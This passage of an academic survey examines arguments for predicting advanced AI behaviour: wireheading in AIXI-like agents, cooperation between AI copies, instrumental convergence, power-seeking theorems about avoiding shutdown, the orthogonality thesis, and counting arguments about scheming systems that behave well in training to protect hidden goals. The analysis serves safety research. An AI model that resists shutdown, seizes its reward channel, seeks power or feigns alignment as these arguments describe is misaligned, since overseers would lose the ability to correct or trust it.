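Ordinary preferences can also depend on history, so the construction is less artificial than it sounds. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, points out that a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has not fallen for a money pump, because they wanted the trip. The traveller looks irrational if utility can depend only on the final state of the world, but if it can depend on the whole history, no one's behaviour ever looks irrational.

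Grace accepts Shah's construction but makes two replies. One is that the argument for goal-directed AI was always about probability. Even if consistency rules out no behaviour, it may still make some kinds much more likely. The other is that a system can look consistent from outside while its internal preferences conflict. She compares two couples, each in a parked car. One couple is happy there, while the other is arguing about whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look identical, but the second will probably drive off once the argument is over.

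Grace gives the example of an AI assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings, so it pays $6 for what it originally had for $5. Someone could invent a utility function that these choices maximise. But if the assistant wants its user to have a gym and to keep their money, then the assistant, its developer and its user all have a reason to fix the inconsistency. Grace expects such fixes to leave a system's goals roughly the same while reducing waste, and rarely to produce a system that cares only about its own twitching.

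She does not know how strong this pressure is, and notes that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. Her argument also applies only to a system that already has something like preferences.

Training gives a more concrete reason to expect goal-directed systems. When developers grade a system on whether it completed a long task, strategies that go round in circles score badly and training tends to remove them, which favours systems that act to bring about particular results. A system that valued an arbitrary list of actions would also need a list covering every possible history, which would be far too long to store. These are good reasons to restrict the utility function, but they depend on how people build AI, and we would have to check them again if the methods changed.

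Tarsney handles the problem by explicitly assuming that an agent's utility depends only on the final outcome it reaches. He allows any ranking of outcomes and treats expected-utility maximisation as a substantive assumption about how well the agent pursues its goals. Theorems about whether such agents would seek power start from assumptions of this sort. We need experiments to find out how closely language models fit these assumptions.

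### Studying designs before anyone can build them

Another way to restrict the model is to specify a particular kind of agent in full and prove what it would do. In *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser and Bill Hibbard call this approach "exploratory engineering", a term they take from the engineer Eric Drexler, who used it for the study of devices that known physical law allows but nobody can yet make. For example, the physicist Richard Feynman argued in 1959 that the laws of physics would let someone write the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin. In 2007, Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on a smaller area.

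For AI, Muehlhauser and Hibbard's main example is AIXI, the idealised agent that could at best draw at tic-tac-toe against a careful adult. Marcus Hutter invented AIXI and specified it completely. It considers every computable hypothesis about how the world works, and gives simpler ones more weight. Each extra bit in the shortest program for a hypothesis halves its starting weight, so a hypothesis whose shortest program is ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI updates these weights from its observations using Bayes' theorem, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

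No computer could run AIXI, because its calculation never finishes. Muehlhauser and Hibbard therefore rely on finite versions, one of which has played Pac-Man, and say the results they describe do not need infinite computation.

The best-known result concerns wireheading, in which an agent that maximises a reward signal takes control of the inputs that carry its reward. Rats did something similar in experiments in the 1950s, when they repeatedly pressed a lever that stimulated the reward circuits in their brains, even instead of eating. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau proved that several kinds of AIXI-like agent would wirehead. Daniel Dewey showed in the same year that reward-maximising agents will in general find and alter whatever produces their rewards. If people were handing out the rewards, the agent would try to replace them with a more reliable mechanism.

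The same work also suggested remedies. Ring and Orseau found that some kinds of agent resist wireheading. Hibbard proved in 2012 that an agent can avoid wireheading if it has some advance knowledge of its environment and its utility depends on its internal model of the world, so that it gains nothing by faking its input. Dewey proposed agents that treat people's preferences as unknown and learn about them from evidence that the designers specify. Orseau and Ring later showed that when an agent's surroundings can alter its memory, even the simplest agent that acts partly at random can sometimes do better than the most intelligent agent that does not.

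These predictions are much more specific than those from expected utility alone, because the analysis specifies what the agent wants. They apply to a real system only if it resembles the model in the relevant way. A system that learned from rewards but came to want something other than reward would have no reason to seize the reward signal. Muehlhauser and Hibbard acknowledge that some experts doubt approximating AIXI is a good route to human-level AI, and the leading systems of 2026 are language models with a very different design.

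### Cooperation between copies

Expected utility theory doesn't specify how an agent should judge what would happen if it chose differently. Every reasonable method gives the same answer in most situations, but they give different answers when one agent's choice is linked to another's. Such links could be common among AI systems, since a company can run thousands of copies of one model.

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. In an illustrative version, each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Suppose an agent plays against an exact copy of itself, and each cares only about its own points.

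An agent that follows causal decision theory judges an action only by what it would cause. It cannot affect its copy's choice, so it treats that choice as fixed. If *p* is the probability that the copy cooperates, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1, so defecting is always one point better. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1 point each.

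Under evidential decision theory, an agent treats its choice as evidence about what its copy will do. An exact copy in the same position will choose the same way, so the agent expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and therefore cooperates.

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017, treats the choice as the output of a procedure that both players are running. The agent asks which output would give the best result if every system running the procedure produced it. This theory also favours cooperating, because the agent gets 2 points if both players cooperate and 1 if both defect.

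The evidential and functional theories can still disagree when the other player is similar but not identical. If the two will choose alike with probability *q*, an evidential agent cooperates when 2*q* > 3(1 − *q*) + *q*, or when *q* is above 75%. A functional agent also needs to know why they choose alike. If the reason is not a shared procedure, it disregards the correlation and defects. There is no agreed test for when two different programs count as running the same procedure.

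So a forecaster who knows that identical AI systems maximise expected utility still cannot tell whether they would cooperate. But if all the copies want the same outcome for the world, rather than something for themselves, they face no dilemma, and every decision theory recommends cooperating. An agent that follows causal decision theory may also anticipate such dilemmas. If it expects to be copied tomorrow, it has a reason to change itself today, because the change would cause its future copies to cooperate.

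### Agents that can read each other's code

Agents that are not copies might cooperate if each could read the other's program. In Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each player submits a program that reads the text of the other player's program and then cooperates or defects. One such program cooperates if the other text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they get 2 points each. A player who switches to any other program will face defection and get 1 point at most, so neither has a reason to switch. Even a causal decision theorist would submit this program, because the submitted text affects what the other program does.

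The arrangement is fragile, however. Two programs that behave identically will defect against each other if one of them contains an extra space.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano, Fallenstein et al., 2014) replaces the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though it seems that each should get stuck waiting for the other. To see why, let S be the statement that both cooperate. If a proof of S existed, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates and would therefore cooperate, which would make S true. The FairBots' own proof system can carry out this reasoning, so it can prove that if S is provable, then S is true. Löb's theorem (1955) shows that any system of this kind that can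 prove such a statement about S can also prove S. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate.

Two FairBots can cooperate even if different people wrote them differently. FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided its proof system proves only true statements. It does cooperate with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn it 3 points. Barasz and colleagues designed another program, PrudentBot, which defects against such a program but still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself. AI systems that could read each other's code might therefore cooperate among themselves and still exploit anyone who cooperated unconditionally.

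All of this requires short programs whose behaviour can be proved. Two companies could let their models inspect each other's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what a neural network does, but nobody knows how to prove from those weights how a model would act in a negotiation. Each model would also have to check that the weights it inspected belonged to the system it was dealing with.

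## Deriving what it would seek whatever its final goals

To predict what a rational agent will do, a forecaster generally needs to know what it wants. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, partly removes this requirement with his instrumental convergence thesis.

The thesis has two parts. Certain things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those things. Bostrom thinks this kind of prediction becomes more useful as agents become more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would help it. He discusses five such goals and gives exceptions to each:

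| Instrumental goal | Why it usually helps | When it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal | Software that can copy itself may not care about any one copy |
| Keeping its final goals | An agent whose goals change will stop working towards its present ones | Others may make deals only with an agent that adopts a new goal, such as keeping its promises |
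| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | The agent may have reliable advisers, or the improvement may cost too much |
| Better technology | It produces more of what the agent wants from the same inputs | Developing it and learning to use it may cost more than it is worth |
| Resources | Matter, energy and computing power can serve almost any goal | Rivals may already hold them, or the agent may lack the technology to use them cheaply |

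Bostrom gives the sea squirt as an example of cognition that is no longer worth the resources it uses. The larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

Bostrom's boldest claim is that even an agent that wanted only to make 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources after it had finished, because it could use them to check repeatedly that there really were 32. Each check would be less useful than the one before, but still worth doing if it required no sacrifice and the agent had no better use for its time. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence with very advanced technology and no rivals could obtain resources with that little sacrifice. He is much less sure about an agent that competes with others of similar power.

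The thesis predicts what an agent would try to get, but not how. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives". Bostrom avoids the word because an agent can pursue an instrumental goal without feeling any urge to. Most people, whatever else they want from life, file their tax returns to save themselves trouble, not because they have an urge to file. He also warns against relying on good behaviour that is only instrumental. An agent that wanted only to calculate digits of pi might cooperate with people for years, then turn on them once it expected to get more digits by destroying them.

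### Three claims of increasing strength

Two philosophers have argued that the second part of Bostrom's thesis does not follow from the first. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- Goal Realization: several things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
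- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power, with catastrophic results.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that something useful may also not be worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him, but he does not try to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. An AI that wanted only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be making a mistake to stop and gather resources on the way.

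The step to the third claim is even larger. Most people want a salary, few would rob a bank to get more, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Arguments that a superintelligence would cause a catastrophe by seeking power depend on this third claim, and Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments do not establish it. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that even the first claim requires an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and doubts that the existing accounts support the conclusions about AI's dangers.

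### Counting outcomes

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove part of the thesis mathematically. In a simplified version of their argument, an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or enter a room where it can choose any of three outcomes. A forecaster who knows nothing about the agent's goals can treat the value of each outcome as an independent draw from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best. Three of the four are in the room, so an agent that picks the best outcome avoids shutdown with probability 3/4. With 99 outcomes in the room, the probability would be 99%.

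Turner and colleagues do not need to assume independent draws. They take any set of values and consider every way of reassigning those values to the outcomes. Four different values can be assigned in 24 ways, and 18 of those put the highest value in the room. They say an action "tends to be optimal" if, for any starting set of values, at least as many reassignments favour it as favour the alternative.

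They prove their results for Markov decision processes, which are simple model worlds with a finite number of states, where an agent collects a reward in each state it visits. Their main result about shutdown concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time, so only where they end up matters. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on the final screen, while a player who stays alive can still end up in thousands of other situations. Most goals therefore favour staying alive, including goals that have nothing to do with the game's score. The argument requires a patient agent, because one that cared only about the next step would compare just two states, shutdown and the room, and would be as likely to choose one as the other.

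Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as the average, over possible goals, of how well the agent could do from there:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the value of the best plan that starts in *s*, and E is the average over goals. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in *s*, because the agent cannot change it. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient agents, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the room has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

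Sometimes most agents would choose an option that gives them less power. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one option has a power of 3/4 and the other 2/3. The first option has only a 1/3 probability of being optimal, because it is a detour for most goals.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) states that it does not prove that a superintelligence would seek power. Its agents always act optimally and can see the whole state of their world, neither of which is realistic. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimal behaviour. It shows that similar tendencies arise in any decision procedure that is "retargetable" enough, meaning roughly that changing its goal can redirect its choices towards the larger set of options. This makes the argument less dependent on the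 disputed claim that capable systems would maximise expected utility.

### Dreamland

Thorstad objects that someone could reverse the result by adding harmless outcomes. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep, so for everyone else an agent in Dreamland is much the same as one that has shut down. Suppose Dreamland has 100 states and the room still has three outcomes. By the same reasoning as before, each of the 103 is equally likely to be the best, so the agent chooses Dreamland with probability 100/103, or about 97%.

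Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two unattractive replies. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then developers could remove the danger by building a Dreamland and teaching AI systems about it. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike. In that case the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will choose, and it no longer matters that shutdown is only one state.

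A defender could answer that the argument should count only differences that the agent cares about. If the agent gives all 100 states in Dreamland the same value, they count as one outcome, and the probability that it chooses the room returns to 3/4. But if it also gives the three outcomes in the room the same value, the probability falls to 1/2. The defender therefore has to argue that most goals distinguish between the things an active agent could do in the world, but not between the states in Dreamland. This is plausible for goals such as making paperclips or curing diseases, but it is still an assumption about final goals, and the theorem was supposed to work without one.

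### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Thorstad also argues that Turner and colleagues prove the wrong thing. An AI that avoids shutdown would be harder to stop if it were already trying to disempower humanity, but avoiding shutdown does not show that it would try. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would also gather resources at the expense of others, but they do not prove it. They define power-seeking so broadly that it includes any agent putting itself in a better position to achieve its goals, even if its goal is to help humanity or save the whales.

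A defender can reply that resisting shutdown is dangerous in itself. If developers cannot turn off a misaligned system, they may also be unable to correct it, and it can continue to pursue the wrong goals.

How much power such a system would take from people is less clear. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering pizza. They all want the same toppings, but any of them could change the order just by asking, because the others would defer. Each has complete power over the order without taking any from the others. When people want different things and will not defer, one person can be sure of getting their way only if the others cannot prevent it. An AI that resists shutdown has to take away people's ability to shut it down, but that is far less than disempowering humanity. Whether it would go further depends on its goals and on what it could gain or lose.

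### Power as a range of lotteries

Tarsney wrote partly in response to Gallow and to Thorstad, who had published an earlier version of his criticism as *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney agrees that the existing theorems depend too much on particular kinds of reward and environment, but thinks the basic idea is right and tries to state it more generally.

In his model, an agent makes a series of choices, with chance events in between, until it reaches a final outcome. Each plan available to the agent amounts to a lottery that assigns a probability to every outcome. An agent has more power when it can choose from more lotteries.

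Tarsney then considers a "random agent", which maximises expected utility but has a randomly generated utility function. He allows any method of generating the function that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no possible set of values and almost never makes the agent indifferent to everything. Given a choice between two positions, one of which ranks higher in power, he defines three forms of convergence:

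- Weak: a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower one.
- Strict: it is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position.
- Absolute: it chooses the higher-ranked position with probability 1.

Which form holds depends on how one decides that position A gives more power than position B:

| Why A ranks above B | Strongest form that holds |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and others too | Strict |
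| A extends B's range of lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and others too, once some outcomes swap labels | Weak |
| A extends B's range in every direction, once some outcomes swap labels | Strict |

In the first row, the agent is more likely to choose A than B, but not certain to. Suppose B lets it choose outcome 1 or 2, while A lets it choose 1, 2 or 3. If outcome 3 is its favourite, which happens a third of the time, it chooses A. Otherwise both positions are equally good and it picks one at random. Overall, it chooses A with probability 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3, or 2/3.

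For an absolute result, suppose option B gives each of the three outcomes a probability of 1/3, while option A lets the agent raise any one of them to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/4. Unless the agent is indifferent between the three outcomes, it does better by choosing A and raising its favourite. Tarsney thinks money, energy and computing power may work roughly like this, if they help an agent with any aim. An agent would then accept at least a small risk to get them.

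Allowing outcome labels to be swapped weakens the results. Suppose B gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A lets the agent choose between two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns B's lottery into the first of A's, so A ranks higher. But an agent chooses B if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and A if it prefers outcome 2. A random agent is equally likely to have either preference, so A's extra lottery doesn't make the agent more likely to choose A.

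Tarsney's model supports the claim that most agents would try to survive. A destroyed agent can no longer influence anything, so it faces a single lottery. If it survived, it could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, or choose one of many others. His definition also suggests a better answer to Dreamland. If the agent could count sheep just as well outside, staying out would offer everything Dreamland offers and more. The agent would then have no reason to enter, however many states Dreamland had.

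The same reasoning applies to information. An agent that learns something without giving anything up can ignore it and act as it would have anyway, so it loses no options. In practice, however, gaining information usually means giving something up, and most choices rule out something that another choice would allow. Tarsney accepts that real options will rarely satisfy either of the conditions that don't involve swapped labels.

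### Why no complete ranking exists

One might hope to fix this with a better measure of power that could compare any two positions. Tarsney proves that no such measure could tell a forecaster which position a random agent is more likely to choose in every case. With three outcomes, suppose the agent has two options:

- Eliminate: it rules out one outcome of its choice, and the other two each have a probability of 1/2.
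- Boost: it raises one outcome of its choice to a probability of 3/5, and the other two each have a probability of 1/5.

Suppose an agent values one outcome at 0 and the other two at 1. Eliminating the bad outcome guarantees a good one, so that option is worth 1. Boosting a good outcome gives a 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5 chance of a good one, so that option is worth only 4/5, and the agent chooses to eliminate the bad outcome.

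An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other two at 0 chooses to boost the good outcome. Boosting gives it a 3/5 chance of that outcome, while eliminating a bad outcome gives it a 1/2 chance.

Some agents want power to protect themselves from a bad outcome, and others want it to secure a good one. Tarsney's conditions allow one method of generating goals that almost always produces the first kind of agent, and another that almost always produces the second. A measure that ranked eliminating above boosting would therefore make the wrong prediction under the second method, and the opposite ranking would be wrong under the first.

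A forecaster can get an answer by assuming more about the agent's goals. Any agent prefers to eliminate if the value it gives the middle outcome is more than a third of the way from its value for the worst outcome to its value for the best. If the three values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, this happens with probability 2/3, but a different assumption about the values could give a different probability.

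### When near-absolute power is available

Prediction becomes easier if an agent could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any expected-utility maximiser, because it could choose the outcome it most prefers. Real agents could at most come close, but near-absolute power would be almost as attractive.

Suppose each of the two agents above could seek enough power to give any outcome it chose a probability of 98%, leaving 1% for each of the others. The agent that likes only one outcome would value this power at 0.98, compared with 0.6 for its best alternative. If failure were worth 0, it would seek the power as long as the chance of failure were below about 39%. The agent that dislikes only one outcome would value the same power at 0.99. It can already get 1 by eliminating the bad outcome, so it would not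 seek more power even if success were guaranteed.

Most agents therefore have reason to seek near-absolute power, except those that already expect to get nearly everything they want or would have to give up too much to gain it. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may be a good guide to an AI whose superhuman abilities give it a real chance of such power. The idea may be of little use for predicting AI systems in a world with many powerful actors, where seeking power is risky and can mean giving up other things they want. He adds that the exact probability may not matter much to people who worry about catastrophe, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be alarming.

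### Biases that random desires produce

Gallow also starts with random desires, but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. One reason is that his agents can care about what they do as well as how things end up. An AI that wants to calculate pi might dislike stopping to seize resources, even if this would let it calculate more digits later. No two actions then lead to exactly the same result, and none is certain to be worse than another. Tarsney accepts that such preferences would rule out absolute convergence. He expects the weaker forms to hold, because a random agent is as likely to enjoy seeking power as to dislike it.

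Gallow assumes that a forecaster expects every possible world to satisfy the agent equally well and learns nothing about the value of one world from the value of another. The agent is then equally likely to prefer either action in a single choice between two. With *n* actions, the probability that it chooses any given one is at least 1/2^(n−1), so at least 25% for three actions. He finds three biases in the agent's choices that allow a forecaster to do better than chance.

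The first is towards actions that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an action that could lead to four equally likely worlds is the average of four random values, so it is usually close to the middle. The expected utility of an action with only one possible result is a single random value, which varies twice as much, so that action is more likely to be either the best or the worst of several options. Gallow doubts that this favours the goals on Bostrom's list. An agent that enhanced its own intelligence, for instance, might not know what it would choose afterwards.

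The agent is also biased towards keeping its present desires. Suppose it will later choose between A and B, but would certainly choose A if it changed its desires now. There are three possible results: it keeps its desires and gets A, keeps them and gets B, or changes them and gets A. If the values of these results are independent draws from the same distribution, there is a 2/3 probability that the best result is one in which it keeps its desires. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. But Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

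The last bias is towards actions that allow more choices later, for the same reason that the room is more attractive than shutdown. This bias can also favour risking death. Gallow imagines an agent that can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Only one plan begins with staying safe, while many begin with pulling the trigger, so Gallow expects an agent with random desires to be much more likely to play. In a later exchange about a draft of his paper, he acknowledged that plans with many later choices also leave more to chance, so two of his biases can conflict. He had no idea which would be stronger in the case they were discussing.

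Even when a bias clearly favours an action, the action may remain unlikely. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably pick neither. The biases also do not clearly favour getting rid of people. Humans might threaten an agent's future choices, but an agent also tends to face more choices in a world with other decision-makers. Gallow concludes that his results give at most weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

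### Goals that fit the training

All these arguments treat an agent's goals as random, but developers train AI systems to have particular goals. Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the values it actually assigns to its options, not on other ways of assigning those values. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives these two options would make him a robber, but he could not easily have turned out that way. If he could also blackmail or murder her, most ways of assigning his values to the four options would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one.

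In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that an agent learns some goal in training, and consider every goal for which its behaviour in training would have been optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Its behaviour fit both the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

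Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new situation from which it can't return to any state it visited in training. It can shut down, or carry on and reach any of *n* states that it can revisit forever. Shutdown gives its reward only once, while the other states can give theirs repeatedly, and a patient agent values those later rewards too. So shutdown is the best choice only if its reward is higher than that of any of the *n* states. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and one of those states produces a goal that favours carrying on. The new goal fits the training equally well, because the agent never visited either state in training. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore corresponds to *n* different goals that favour carrying on, so at least n/(n+1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or 90% if there are nine such states.

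The proof shows that good behaviour in training does not rule out goals that lead an agent to avoid shutdown later. However, it relies on several assumptions that Krakovna and Kramar list as open to question. One is that rewards are never negative. If continuing to run could bring negative rewards, the agent might prefer to shut down. The proof also still depends on counting states, so replacing shutdown with a large Dreamland could reverse its conclusion.

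The most important assumption is that training picks at random from the goals that fit it. Thorstad expects broad training to make dangerous goals less likely than random selection would. He argues that a system trained on text about almost every subject is much less likely to misunderstand its task than a simple agent trained on one game. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training could instead favour dangerous goals. If a system with such goals expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, it would behave well to earn high rewards, and those rewards would reinforce the dangerous goals behind its good behaviour.

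## Estimating what its final goals would be

A forecaster who expects a superintelligence to reach its final goal still has to work out what that goal is. Knowing that it would try to survive and gather resources is not enough to predict whether it would be dangerous, because it might use those resources to cure diseases or to make paperclips, and it might or might not care about the people in its way.

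Knowing what developers want helps predict a system's final goals only if they can give it the goals they intend, and people disagree about whether they can. Bostrom adds that a system made by copying a human brain in detail, unlike the leading systems of 2026, may inherit that person's motives, though the copying or later upgrades could corrupt them.

### The orthogonality thesis

If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is true, intelligence alone does not guarantee that a system will work out what is good and then do it, although some people hope that a sufficiently intelligent one would. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, and this skill can serve almost any end. He allows a few exceptions. For instance, a system with very little memory could not hold a very complicated goal, and one that strongly wanted to be unintelligent might not stay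 intelligent for long.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis, which excludes goals too complex for the agent to use and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He imagines AIXI, which works with any reward signal, designing a system that has the same goal but could exist in the real world. Anyone who denies the thesis has to say that, for some goals, both AIXI and a human society that spent a million years trying would fail to design such a system.

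Armstrong's other main argument uses an "oracle", a superintelligence that only answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. If people could build one, they could connect it to a human-level AI with any goal they liked. That AI would ask about each of its options and choose the one that best served its goal, so the two together would be a superintelligence with that goal. Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore deny that an oracle could be built, even though every superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its actions.

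### Whether intelligence leads to morality

The main objection comes from moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argues that if this man were fully rational, he would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. It argues that a system vastly smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would likewise see that paperclips are not worth pursuing and stop. The post admits that there are a few clever creationists, but says we should still expect an AI that reasons well about everything to discover that evolution is true.

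Bostrom gives several reasons why a superintelligent system might not act morally even if there are moral truths to discover. If David Hume was right that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire, a system could know every moral truth and have no desire to act on it. If Hume was wrong, the system might still have some other desire strong enough to override what it knew. It might also be excellent at planning but lack whatever ability people need to grasp moral truths, just as Derek Parfit's imagined man, who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays, could still be a brilliant planner.

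The comparison with creationism supports only part of the objection. A system that predicts the world well has to get biology right, so it has a reason to accept evolution. To predict what people will do, it also needs to know what they consider wrong, but it can use that knowledge without sharing their concern, as a historian can understand a religion without following it. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* similarly argues that if aliens offered you a fortune to make paperclips, you could work out how to make a great many. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could plan at least as well, unless wanting them required some defect in its reasoning.

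Even if the moral argument succeeded, it would not be reassuring, because nobody knows whether the true morality would favour human survival.

### What the thesis leaves open

The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and gives no probabilities for them. Bostrom says in a footnote that it is about logical possibility, and Armstrong thinks it is useful to AI designers mainly as a warning that making an AI intelligent will not by itself give it good goals. Real developers will try to give an AI goals from a small part of the possible range, and may or may not succeed.

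*A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* objects that people often move from this modest claim to a much stronger one, that intelligence and goals are statistically unrelated and a superintelligence's goals are therefore almost certain to be bad. In practice, intelligence and goals could be closely related. For example, nearly all developers want a system that is compatible with human life, and such a system may be no harder to build than any other kind. Bostrom expects a less comforting relationship, because he thinks an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build than one with human values.

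### Counting the possible goals

People often estimate which goals a superintelligence would probably have, rather than merely could have, by counting possible goals. They argue that only a tiny share of the vast number of possible goals is compatible with human survival, so unless training selects strongly for that share, a superintelligence will probably have a goal outside it.

This relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities are equally likely if there is no reason to favour any of them. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses a puzzle called Bertrand's paradox to show the difficulty with this principle. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle, meaning a straight line between two points on the circle, is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the same circle.

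- Suppose all endpoints are equally likely. Turn the triangle so that one corner is at the chord's first endpoint. The chord is longer than a side only if its other endpoint lands between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle. The probability is 1/3.
- Suppose all midpoints are equally likely. The chord is longer than a side only if its midpoint is less than half a radius from the centre. That inner circle has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

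Both answers treat the possibilities evenly but divide them differently, and the puzzle has no correct answer until someone says how the chord is drawn. Similarly, a forecaster could count goals as English sentences, as computer programs or as settings of a neural network's weights, and has no reason to expect these methods to give the same answer.

One commenter replied that good goals would be a tiny share of possible goals under almost any way of dividing them up, unless someone deliberately built in a lot of information about human values. The post's author answered that hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet natural selection produces legs easily. Developers do put a lot of information about human values into training, so the number of possible goals matters less than how well training selects among them.

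### Belrose and Pope's critique

*Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom*, by the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), argues against a version of the counting argument that concerns scheming, where an AI behaves well during training only to protect some other aim. Joe Carlsmith set out this version in a report. He noted that a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, while an honest system needs a fairly specific one, so in this sense there are more possible schemers.

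Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never learn anything general. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 addition problems out of 100 million. An astronomical number of functions give the right answers to those 992 problems, and almost all of them are wrong about nearly everything else. Someone counting functions would therefore expect the network to fail on new problems, but such networks do generalise. Other researchers deliberately made networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. These bad networks were often close to the good ones that ordinary training finds, so training must favour the good ones heavily. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

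Their critics answer that they should have counted networks instead of functions. A simple function leaves many of a network's weights free to vary, so more networks implement it. Counting networks therefore correctly predicts that the addition network will generalise, but this does not show that training will produce the right goal. In the discussion of the post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that a system with almost any goal would give the right answers in training if it understood that this was the best way to get what it wanted later. He conceded that counting is negligible evidence if there are other reasons to think such scheming is not a realistic possibility.

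Belrose and Pope's example is strong evidence against treating all behaviours that fit the training data as equally likely. It is weaker evidence about goals, because the new addition problems were of the same kind as the old ones, while a superintelligence would have options that no system had in training. Neither side can get a reliable probability by counting alone, because they also need to know which goals training favours.

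### Two ways for training to go wrong

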